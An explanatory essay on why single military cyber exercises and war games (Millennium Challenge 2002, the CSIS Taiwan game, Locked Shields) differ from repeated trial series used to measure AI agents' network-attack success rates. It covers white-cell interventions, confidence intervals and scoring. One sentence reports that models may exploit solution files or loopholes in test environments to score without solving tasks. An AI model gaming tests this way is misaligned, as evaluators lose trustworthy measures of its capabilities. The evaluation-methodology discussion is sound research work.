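# One-off military cyber exercises and repeated trials of AI agents

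## What an exercise produces and what a trial series produces

A military cyber exercise is a planned event in which teams of people attack and defend computer networks according to a scenario, mainly to train and to find weaknesses. It usually takes place on a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines where an attack cannot harm working systems. It produces better-trained people and a list of things to repair. Evaluators of artificial intelligence also use ranges, to measure how often an AI agent (a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps) can break into a network by itself. They run a trial series, in which the agent attempts one scenario repeatedly under fixed conditions. The result is a success rate, such as three in ten attempts, with a margin of error. Confusing the two kinds of result causes problems, for instance when an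 AI system does well in a single exercise and people then cite that as evidence of what the system can generally do.

### The exercise

Exercise staff name their teams by colour. *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a guide from the American non-profit MITRE, describes the usual ones. The red team plays the attacker, and the blue team, normally the people the organisers want to train, defends. The white cell controls the exercise: it introduces events, enforces the rules, keeps score and settles disputes. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (Seker, 2019), from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, adds a green team, which builds and maintains the range, and a yellow team, which gathers reports and keeps the other teams informed. Some white-cell members play careless office workers who click on bad links and then ask the blue team for computer help.

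Planning an exercise takes far longer than running it. For a full live exercise, in which a red team carries out real attacks, Kick allows six to twelve months of planning and another two or three months of build-up before one or two weeks of play. A table-top exercise, in which participants discuss written events together, needs a month or two of planning and lasts three days at most. Over a series of meetings, the planners settle the objectives, then the storyline, and then a script called the master scenario event list. Each entry, or inject, has a time and a note of how the blue team should react. An inject may be technical, such as a phishing email or a flood of traffic, or it may be a news story or a legal question from headquarters. On Seker's timetable, everyone except the blue teams rehearses about a week before the event.

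Once play begins, the white cell sets the pace. In an exercise that the US Air National Guard describes, it moved the timeline forward or held it back depending on how each team was doing. It also fed the blue teams intelligence items and news stories to help them work out who was behind the attacks. The US National Security Agency's *CDX Rules of Engagement* (2016) forbade white-cell members to tell a blue team about the red team's operations or another blue team's tactics. C4ISRNET's *What goes into validating a cyber team* (2017) reports that at US Cyber Command's exercise Cyber Flag, at least three observers sat with the participants and entered their actions into a database. Assessors could also use a display of network traffic to replay how the defenders had reacted to a particular attack.

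The white cell sometimes also has to rule on what an action achieved, which is called adjudication. It can even supply the result itself. Kick advises the white cell to have a "paper card" ready in case the red team fails to get in. The card is a written notice that stands in for the attack, so that the defenders can still practise their response. In another of Kick's examples, the red team scans the network and the blue team doesn't notice. The staff might then send someone to coach the defenders on reading their logs, and repeat a similar scan later to see whether they have learned. These interventions make good sense for teaching, but they make measurement awkward because the final record mixes what the teams achieved with what the white cell arranged. Nobody can work out from that record how often the attack would have succeeded, or gone undetected, without the intervention.

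Scoring doesn't solve the problem. Seker calls it one of the most troubling issues in these exercises, because points depend largely on the white cell's discretion and blue teams are likely to object. Locked Shields, the yearly exercise run by the NATO centre in Tallinn, uses scores, while Cyber Europe, the European Union's exercise, does not. Supporters of scoring say it motivates the teams.

The organisers hold a debrief, called the hotwash, straight after play. They reveal what the red team did and compare the blue team's response with the one they had expected. The planners then write the after-action report, within 21 days on Kick's schedule, and Seker describes a second, private report for each blue team on its own performance. The lessons shape the next edition. If the defenders coped too easily, Kick suggests a more complex scenario and more advanced attacks the following year. Organisers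 could hardly repeat the same exercise anyway, since people who have played a scenario know what is coming.

An exercise can serve its purpose without estimating how often a given attack works, so the lack of an estimate is not a defect. In June 2019 twenty teams, some of them multinational, spent a week at Cyber Flag defending an imitation of a port's control network. The U.S. Department of War said the aim was to build a community of defenders and improve their capability. Kick lists twelve common objectives for exercises, none of which requires such an estimate. They include checking that staff detect hostile activity, exposing weak procedures and improving coordination.

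### The trial series

A trial series repeats one scenario with the same agent. The network, the agent's starting position, its objective and the rules stay fixed, as do the model version, tools and instructions. Each attempt, called a run, begins in a clean copy of the range and continues without outside help until a stopping rule ends it. A run succeeds if a program can confirm that the agent reached the objective, for example that it read out a secret file on the last server. The completion rate is the share of runs that succeed. Evaluators often also record milestones, which are intermediate steps that a program can check, because the completion rate counts a run that gets most of the way as a failure, just like one that gets nowhere.

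The clean start matters because an agent can build on what an earlier run left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* summarises work in which researchers saw one AI model use the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Runs that share a machine in this way are not separate attempts, and a later success may be partly due to an earlier run.

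The stopping rule is often a token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the language model may read and write in a run. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, suggests looking at the cost per success at several budgets. With a small budget, hardly any run succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end. The cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, and that is a sensible place to set the limit if money is short.

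Evaluators should also fix the number of runs in advance. If they instead ran an agent with a true success rate of 30% until it first succeeded, then reported one success out of the total attempts, the reported rates would average about 52%.

AI testing adopted this way of thinking rather late. Miller (2024) pointed out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, and that the literature on them had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. By July 2026, a group of government evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had published official guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials of every test item and reporting uncertainty with every result. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, but many of its practices carry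 over to them.

### Why runs differ

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, but runs still differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes this to the systems that run the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding varies with the hardware, how the machine splits up the work, and how it batches requests. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked.

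The agent's environment also adds variation between trials. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan et al., 2025) points to tool errors, timeouts, retry rules and environment delays. On a cyber range, a port scan that times out might list nine machines instead of the usual ten, and the agent would then plan without the tenth.

Small differences of this sort grow, because everything an agent has written and seen so far feeds into its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues twice had the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, try to add a feature to the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code generally. The first run then looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole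 directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

Network attacks are probably at least as prone to this as programming. An agent's first target determines which passwords it finds, and those passwords determine where it can go next, so two runs with the same starting position may soon take quite different paths. Attacks on whole networks are also long, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect.

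### What a count of successes is worth

The simplest way to handle all this is to treat each run as the toss of a biased coin. A run succeeds with some unknown probability p, which is the same every time, and the runs don't influence one another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, build their analysis on this model. If x of n runs succeed, the natural estimate of p is x/n. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

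√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With p = 0.3 and ten runs, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. This example is realistic, since UK AISI found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Since p is unknown, the textbook shortcut is to substitute the observed rate and go 1.96 standard errors up and down from it. This gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true rate that is compatible with the observed runs. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the shortcut for large samples, but with few runs it fails badly. After one success in one run, for example, the observed rate is 1, so p(1 − p) and the standard error are both zero. The interval then has no width, which would mean that a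 single run had established the true rate exactly. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) showed that the usual error bars are mostly far too narrow on small data sets.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, is a better choice. For every candidate value of p, one works out the standard error that this value would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Writing r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the values that survive are those between the two ends of

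( r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For one success in one run this boils down to p ≥ 1/(1 + z²), or about 0.21.

| Successes | Runs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

So an agent that succeeds at its only attempt may be one that almost always succeeds, or one that fails three times in four. The stricter Clopper–Pearson method gives an even wider range. It keeps every success rate p that would produce a result this good at least 2.5% of the time, which for a single success means everything from 2.5% to 100%. An exercise in which an AI system attempts a scenario once gives at best this much information about its success rate, and the white cell's actions may reduce it further.

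### Retries

How much a given p should worry a defender depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If an attacker makes k independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, which AI researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, which they call pass^k, is p^k. Those two names are easy to confuse, and the plainer names are "at-least-one success" and "every-time success".

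If an agent has a p = 0.3 chance of succeeding at a scenario in each of k = 10 independent trials, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The probability that it succeeds every time is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

At-least-one success is the right measure for an attacker who can retry with little penalty. For an attacker with a single chance, k = 1 and both formulas reduce to p, so the relevant figure is 30%, and quoting 97% would be badly misleading. Every-time success suits an operation that has to work at each of several targets, perhaps because the first failure would give it away. The 97% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. A failed attempt has no consequences on a range where nobody is watching, but a real defender may notice the first attempt and block later ones, so that p falls with successive attempts.

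Uncertainty about p also makes the 97% uncertain. If the 30% comes from three successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval for p is 11% to 60%, which gives a range from 68% to more than 99.9% for at least one success in ten tries. Ten runs are also too few to check the 97% directly. They do allow a direct estimate for small k. They form 45 pairs, and 21 of these contain no success, so the estimate for k = 2 is 24/45, or 53%. But they contain only one group of ten, so for k = 10 the same method gives 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise. Milletarì and Kundu note that a series without a single success gives an estimate of zero for every k, which does not prove that p is zero.

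### Faults that every run shares

Everything so far concerns sampling error, which is the part of a result that depends on which runs happened to be observed. More runs reduce it, but they don't remove systematic error, which is a fault that all the runs share.

For example, an agent with too small a token budget may fail a long task every time although it has the skill to finish, and a hundred such failures would produce a narrow interval near zero. According to The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Faults can also inflate scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may find solution files left in the test environment,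 or exploit some other loophole, and so score highly without solving the task. Neither kind of fault shows in the statistics of the series, so somebody has to read the logs to find it.

The choice of scenario raises a related difficulty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency, separates performance on the particular items in a test from performance on the wider population of similar items. Here the items are networks. Suppose an evaluator draws M scenarios at random from the kind of network that matters and makes N runs on each. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate (the square of its standard error) is

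τ²/M + q/(NM)

where τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from one scenario to another, and q is the average of p(1 − p). Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs on each, the standard error came to 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as if each were a fresh task gave 2.5 points, nearly three times too small.

The formula assumes that the scenarios are sampled fairly. If they are not, Milletarì and Kundu add, more attempts cannot correct the mix. A series on a single network has M = 1, so the first term stays at its full size however many attempts are made, and that size cannot be estimated from one network.

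## Two war games: Millennium Challenge 2002, played once, and the CSIS Taiwan game, played 24 times

White-cell interventions do little harm in a training exercise, but they can spoil an event meant to test something. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game about a conflict in the Persian Gulf. It wasn't a cyber exercise, but it had a red team, a blue team and a white cell, and both its organisers and its red commander have explained at length what they did. Two decades later the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times under written rules, which avoided some of these difficulties but not others.

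### A test of a theory of war

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002, on orders from Congress. According to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), it cost $250 million and involved some 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, with 42 computer models joined into one simulation. Most of the war took place in that simulation, but troops acted out parts of it, including a parachute drop and an amphibious landing, at training sites across the United States.

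The command wanted to test rapid decisive operations, the idea that American forces could finish in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. Two other ideas were meant to make this possible. Effects-based operations meant choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions for their effect on the enemy's will and ability to fight, not just for how much they destroyed. Operational net assessment was a shared body of analysis that the staff would use to predict how the enemy would react. According to Myers, the hypothesis was that a headquarters equipped with both could carry out rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy in 2007.

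Blue played the United States, with 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. (In war games, blue is usually one's own side, even when it invades.) Red had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, who played a rogue commander controlling part of a country resembling Iran or Iraq. Drawing on interviews with most of the senior officers, Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper personally and announced beforehand that Red would be able to win.

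### The opening attack

Blue began with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper concluded that an invasion was coming and decided to strike first. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which remained secret until 2024, describes how Red hid its preparations from American eavesdropping. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to pilots with lights. On 26 July Red rehearsed the air attack over land with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft and noticed no reaction from Blue.

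Once the Blue fleet was within range, Red fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. The fleet's defences couldn't handle so many threats at once. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper told him the attack was over in five or perhaps ten minutes.

The result was spectacular, but it wasn't a clean measure of what such an attack would do. Kernan explained why at a press briefing that September (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes, and the simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet sat just off the enemy's shore. The navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. Staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the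 systems had been firing at commercial traffic.

Van Riper concedes a related fault in the model, where some of Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer who had estimated the losses recounted them without any hits from the air, and only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off the list. This fault therefore made little difference, but the recount did not account for the fleet's position or the missing self-defence.

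### Refloating the fleet

After the sinking, Kernan still had troops waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego for the live part of the invasion. Congress had required live forces, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because of the war in Afghanistan. If play had stopped, thousands of people would have lost training time their services had set aside, and most of the event's other experiments would have been lost too.

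Kernan told the white cell to restore the ships. Van Riper says the controllers counted four as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He says they got this figure by working backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

Refloating the fleet was a sensible way to save the training. Zenko calls the exercise corrupted, but he told Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, that a command running such an event will refloat the fleet if it has to. But Bell's staff now knew how Red fought, so the restored fleet was not the clean start that a series of trials needs. They applied what they had learned and beat off Red's later attacks.

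The controllers also increasingly restricted Red. They changed the night-time rules on 28 and 29 July, and the final version let Blue start ground combat at night while Red could only defend. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the staff planned to turn off any that survived. The white cell also forbade Red to shoot at the transport aircraft. Six days into the exercise Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

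Kernan had a reason for at least some of this. For instance, the white cell refused to let Red use chemical weapons. Kernan pointed out that real commanders would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had no spare days or other training areas.

Other rulings are harder to defend as safety or scheduling measures. On 5 August Blue's planners found that they could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands. The white cell told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also wanted to kill the Red commander, but its sensors failed to find him, although his location had been in the simulation since 1 August. So from 5 August the staff scripted his whereabouts every day until his planned death on 9 August.

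### What the rulings did to the evidence

Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that the command could honestly present the event only as training. Kernan emphatically denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance. He thought Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, and had not seen the constraints on the controllers. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that limits on Red had grown until "the end state was scripted", and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

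When Blue lost ships, the white cell gave them back, and when Blue couldn't take four islands, the white cell required it to take only two. These rulings depended on how play had gone so far, and they pushed it towards the ending that the schedule required. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter, nobody can tell from the room's temperature how cold it is outside. Similarly, Blue's final success reflected the rules and the rulings as well as the strength of the two forces, and nobody can separate these contributions afterwards.

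Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the new concepts work, and that Blue would win a fair game 90% of the time if the concepts work and 30% of the time if they don't. Winning a fair game should then raise that person's confidence in the concepts to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If the white cell makes sure that Blue wins either way, both chances of winning become 100%, so a win provides no evidence and confidence stays at 50%.

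Repetition would not have fixed this. Twenty-four plays under the same policy would have produced 24 Blue victories and a 95% Wilson interval of 86% to 100%. That impressive-looking result would reflect the white cell's determination to finish the exercise. Such adjudication is a systematic error, and it is especially hard to correct because it depends on events in the game. Analysts might later estimate and subtract a constant bias, such as a missile that is always 10% too accurate. To correct for the refloating, they would need to know how both sides would have fought on with most of the Blue fleet gone.

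Controllers sometimes base a ruling on the assumption that the thing being tested works. In a 2001 exercise called Unified Vision, the white cell (the controllers) told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that American sensors would be able to find such targets by the time of the scenario. According to Zenko, Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts.

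Millennium Challenge had a similar weakness in missile defence. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more interceptors of one type than could have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from the interceptors' success.

The practice is much older than computer models. When Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942, they lost several of their carriers in the game. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had planned the battle, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002).

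### What Millennium Challenge did show

Some evidence from Millennium Challenge is still useful. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiments for Joint Forces Command, could see both sides' preparations and knew that Red was about to attack. He watched to see whether Blue's staff would notice, using the analysis from operational net assessment. They didn't, although Bell had sensed that something was coming. The controllers had already limited Red by then, for instance by refusing to let it lay mines or fire on American ships while Blue's forces were deploying. But Cash saw the staff miss the preparations, so this finding didn't depend on a ruling. Even if the simulation greatly overstated how many ships would have sunk, this is fairly good evidence that operational net assessment could fail badly, though it doesn't show how often it would.

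The command accepted some of this. At the September briefing, Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts, although the organisers are often said to have declared them all a success. Of the other two, he said effects-based operations needed more refinement and the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet. The Defense Science Board (2003), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed the results and was also unpersuaded by these two. It was more impressed that a small group of specialists had quickly turned an ordinary army headquarters into one that could command all the services, which people could observe directly whichever side won the war. But the board did not regard the results as conclusive, and criticised the command for mixing what had happened with its own interpretations.

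### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The CSIS game, described in *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), was set in 2026 and needed only a few rooms. Its designers wrote the rules for deciding combat results in advance. They based some on history, for example using Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could land. They based others on weapons data, such as the number of missiles needed to cover an airfield. The same rules applied in every play, so an umpire could not restore a lost fleet to suit the schedule.

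The team first played a base scenario three times, using the value they thought most likely for each important assumption. In the remaining plays they varied the assumptions, asking, for instance, what would happen if the United States stayed out, or if Japan did not let American forces fight from bases on its territory. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a week of play in August 2022, when retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials moved blocks around maps of the Pacific. By the end of that week they had played the game 22 times, with the United States heavily involved in all but one.

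Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reports outcomes ranging from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. In most scenarios the invasion failed and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but CSIS put American and allied losses at hundreds of aircraft, dozens of ships and tens of thousands of troops.

The spread is useful because the team knew what it had changed between scenarios. China won when Taiwan fought alone, and Cancian and colleagues concluded that a successful defence required American forces to be able to use their bases in Japan and to launch mass strikes on the Chinese fleet from beyond the reach of China's defences. A government can act on findings like these without knowing the exact odds of victory. The heavy losses recurred as the assumptions changed, so they probably don't depend on any single one.

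These comparisons still rest on few plays. "Taiwan alone" was played once, and by the Wilson method, a single defeat is compatible with a true chance of successful defence as high as 79%. Even if a side won all three plays of a base scenario, its true chance of winning could be as low as 44%. People can be confident that Taiwan would lose alone mostly because they can follow how it lost and already know the size of the two forces. When an assumption has a less obvious effect, one or two plays on each side of the comparison are too few to tell that effect apart from lucky dice or a better player.

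The share of victories among the 24 plays depends on which assumptions the designers chose to explore and how often, so it isn't a probability of victory. For example, if a defence succeeded 90% of the time with Japanese bases and 20% of the time without them, the expected success rate would be 78% if 20 of the 24 plays included the bases, but 32% if only four did. Turning the plays into a forecast would require the probability that Japan grants the bases, which a war game can't provide.

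Players also learn from earlier games. Someone who lost a fleet by sending it too close to China will probably hold it back next time, and colleagues who hear about it may do the same. Later games are then not independent of earlier ones, and a change in results that seems to come from a new assumption may come from the players' experience. A language model has an advantage here because it can start each run with no memory of the last.

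Written rules can also be wrong. If the rule for anti-ship missiles is too generous, the error affects all 24 plays. But a critic can read the rule, propose a different number and ask for the game to be played again, which nobody can do with Millennium Challenge.

### Should a war game be an experiment?

Kernan insisted that Millennium Challenge was first and foremost an experiment, with a hypothesis to test. But Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003), who studied the navy's part of it in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet*, could not repeat any of the event under the same or altered conditions. They wanted to evaluate a new way of planning operations at sea. Free play, the freedom of both sides to do as they liked, was valuable in a war game, they wrote, but it made resetting impossible.

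That is almost the opposite of Van Riper's complaint, and both are justified. The limits on Red made the contest unfair, but the event still allowed too much freedom for a controlled comparison. The navy analysts also had a problem that changing the amount of freedom would not have solved. The people operating simulated ships sometimes lost them through poor tactics, which had nothing to do with the planning method under study.

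The Defense Science Board doubted that games of this kind could ever resemble experiments in physics, because war is complicated and depends on human behaviour, which makes the variables extremely hard to control. The Board advised the command to run smaller, more frequent experiments and to use them more for discovery than for testing hypotheses. On this view, Van Riper's attack was a great success, because a single play was enough to reveal a danger that the planners had overlooked. Cancian and colleagues made their game more like an experiment by fixing the rules and deliberately varying the assumptions, but they still used human players and played each scenario only a few times.

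The board's advice is right for a game whose value lies in what clever people think of. If Van Riper had had to make the same opening move 24 times, the later plays would have taught the planners little about surprise. But someone who wants to know whether a new planning tool makes surprise less likely has to compare staffs with and without it many times. Kernan took a similar view at the September briefing. He would have preferred to rely on simulation for testing concepts, because the staff can stop, go back and run the same thing again until they have the data they need, without wasting the troops' time.

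## Locked Shields: sixteen teams, one scenario, one score a year

The designers of the Taiwan game ran it 24 times, one after another. In Locked Shields, a large cyber defence exercise, many teams defend copies of the same network during the same two days, and each team receives a score. The exercise resembles a series of repeated trials, but the teams differ far more than their networks do, and each team plays only once.

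The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised Locked Shields almost every year since 2010. According to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), the April 2026 exercise involved 16 blue teams, about 8,000 attacks and more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. The targets included power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system.

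In the scenario, the island state of Berylia is in conflict with its neighbour Crimsonia, and the blue teams are rapid-reaction teams that have come to help Berylia. Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, who helped run the exercise for several years, explain in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022) that a team has one day to get to know its network before the two days of attacks begin. It must keep its services running, write reports, examine digital evidence, answer legal questions and deal with the press. The teams play remotely. *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, describes a joint team that worked from Lillehammer.

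A month earlier the organisers held a rehearsal called the Partners' Run, with 16 other teams from companies, universities and defence organisations, including a joint AI research team. USTP's *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), from an Austrian university that took part, reports roughly 6,000 attacks. The exercise director, Dan Ungureanu, says the organisers use what they learn from the rehearsal to improve the environment for the national teams. The rehearsal is a good way to find faults in the range, but the organisers change the range afterwards, so the March results don't count as 16 more plays of the April scenario.

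### How a team gains and loses points

Software measures whether a team's services are available. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, describes the system that the centre used in 2018. Each of the 22 teams looked after 140 machines with 1,425 services, such as websites and mail servers, and the scoring system tried every service at least once a minute. Availability made up about a third of the points a team could earn. A service worth W points that worked for a fraction U of the time earned

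W^U

points. A service worth 1,000 points therefore earned only about 500 if it worked 90% of the time, and one worth 100 points earned about 63. Pihelgas justifies this harshness by pointing out that companies commonly expect their systems to work 99.9% of the time.

In 2021 the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve, so two teams with identical uptime records could get different scores in different years. According to Mäses and colleagues, the curve assumes that users hardly mind a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and eventually don't care whether a service works 5% or 10% of the time. They concede that nobody has yet shown that real users feel this way.

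Some blue teams have tried to fool the scoring system. They set up dummy services that answered every request but did nothing, or replaced a working website with a static copy. A team that recognised the scoring server could also let it through the firewall and block everyone else, including the attackers. To make the server harder to recognise, it was set to change its network address every five to ten minutes, vary the time between checks and send requests that looked like they came from a Firefox browser. Pihelgas also wrote checks that simulated a customer logging in to an online shop and putting items in the basket.

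White-cell members who play office workers also test the systems. They open a ticket when something doesn't work, and the team loses more points the longer the ticket stays open. It also loses points when an attack succeeds. Mäses and colleagues say that the organisers put as many points at stake for attacks as for uptime, so that teams have no reason to protect their systems by switching them off.

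Software marks most of the forensic puzzles, but human experts grade the reports, legal analyses and media work. They use a scale from 0 to 12, and software converts each grade into points according to the importance of the task. The organisers chose 12 because groups of graders wanted different scales. Graders who want three levels can give 0, 6 or 12, and those who want four can give 0, 4, 8 or 12. Technical tasks usually carry 65–75% of the weight, and reporting, legal and media tasks carry the rest.

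Part of the white cell investigates irregularities and can add or subtract special points. A team might get a bonus if it lost points because the organisers' infrastructure failed, or a penalty if it used dummy services. These rulings are much less of a problem than those in Millennium Challenge, because they correct unfairness and don't steer play towards a planned ending.

### Sixteen teams are not sixteen runs

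The organisers don't normally publish a full breakdown of the scores, but a master's thesis from Tallinn, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), gives the official 2024 figures for four of that year's 18 teams. The table combines some categories. Team P won, and Team J finished in the top three.

| | Team F | Team H | Team J | Team P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 118 | 240 | 285 | 205 |
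| Main aim | Teaching newcomers | Giving many people the experience | Winning | Winning |
| Points lost to attacks | −6,361 | −9,610 | −4,291 | −4,658 |
| Availability and usability | 25,488 | 23,319 | 25,386 | 26,834 |
| Forensics | 6,210 | 8,406 | 7,989 | 8,518 |
| Reports | 14,714 | 13,782 | 16,267 | 13,989 |
| Legal and communications tasks | 14,300 | 19,172 | 17,009 | 19,145 |
| Machine resets and special points | −350 | 0 | 167 | −775 |
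| Total | 54,003 | 55,069 | 62,527 | 63,053 |

Team F lost far fewer points to attacks than Team H and kept its systems in better working order, but it finished lower, mainly because Team H's lawyers earned 14,505 points and Team F's earned 9,511. Counting legal work is reasonable in an exercise about handling a national crisis, but it means the total scores probably put these two teams in the wrong order for keeping attackers out.

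The teams also differed in ways that had little to do with their skill during the exercise. Team P had held two large exercises of its own beforehand. Team F's members had little time to prepare and chose not to reuse whole solutions from earlier years, to keep to the spirit of the event. In Team H, 60–70% of the members were new, and the team had trouble with delays in its connection to the range. Because people, tools and preparation all differ between teams, a difference between two scores could come from any of them.

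The attackers vary as well. Mäses and colleagues write that "treating all teams equally is impossible", because some red-team members have more experience and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. The organisers hold workshops beforehand to even out the attackers' skills and automate some of the attacks. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller Czech exercise in 2017 whose red team had to follow a fixed script, exploiting the weaknesses in the same order against each of five blue teams. This made the attacks more even, but the attackers still had to judge how many points to deduct for each success.

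The teams are also not independent of one another. Parts of their networks join to form Berylia's critical infrastructure, so a team may need its neighbours to keep a connection open before it can distribute power, and one team's mistake can lower another's score.

Suppose none of these problems existed, and an identical attack on all 16 networks got into 12 of them. Every team might have had a 75% chance of being breached, or 12 teams might fall for this attack every time and the other four never. Both explanations fit the result equally well, but the teams are equally good under the first and very different under the second. To find out which is right, the organisers would have to repeat the attack against the same teams, which would by then know about it.

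The final scores have the same problem. Team J had written a script to secure its machines, but because of a misunderstanding nobody ran it, and attacks on its users' computers succeeded in the first phase. Over the whole exercise the team lost 1,887 points in that category. It finished only 526 points behind the winner, so it might well have won without the mistake. A single exercise can't show whether the mistake was bad luck or a sign of poor organisation, so it can't distinguish a team that makes such a mistake in one exercise out of twenty from a much worse team that makes it every other time.

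A lead of 526 points is less than 1% of the winner's total. If chance typically moves a team's score up or down by 500 points, two equally good teams will finish at least 526 points apart almost half the time. Nobody knows whether 500 is the right figure, because estimating it would require the same team to play the same scenario several times.

In 2018 the scoring system made more than 34 million automatic checks in 16 hours of play, which measured each team's uptime very precisely. But a check made a minute after another adds little information, because a server that is down at 10:00 will probably still be down at 10:01. More importantly, all the checks on a team come from the same two days, with the same people and the same accidents, so they don't show how much its result would vary if it played again.

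### One year and the next

Following a team over several years would be hard, because the teams rarely stay the same. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists Germany with Singapore, and Poland with France, among the three highest-scoring teams. A year later, Kovacs's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) lists France with Sweden, Latvia with Singapore, and Germany with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland in the top three. Poland teamed up with the Czech Republic that year and came fourth, according to CZ Defence's *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields* (2026).

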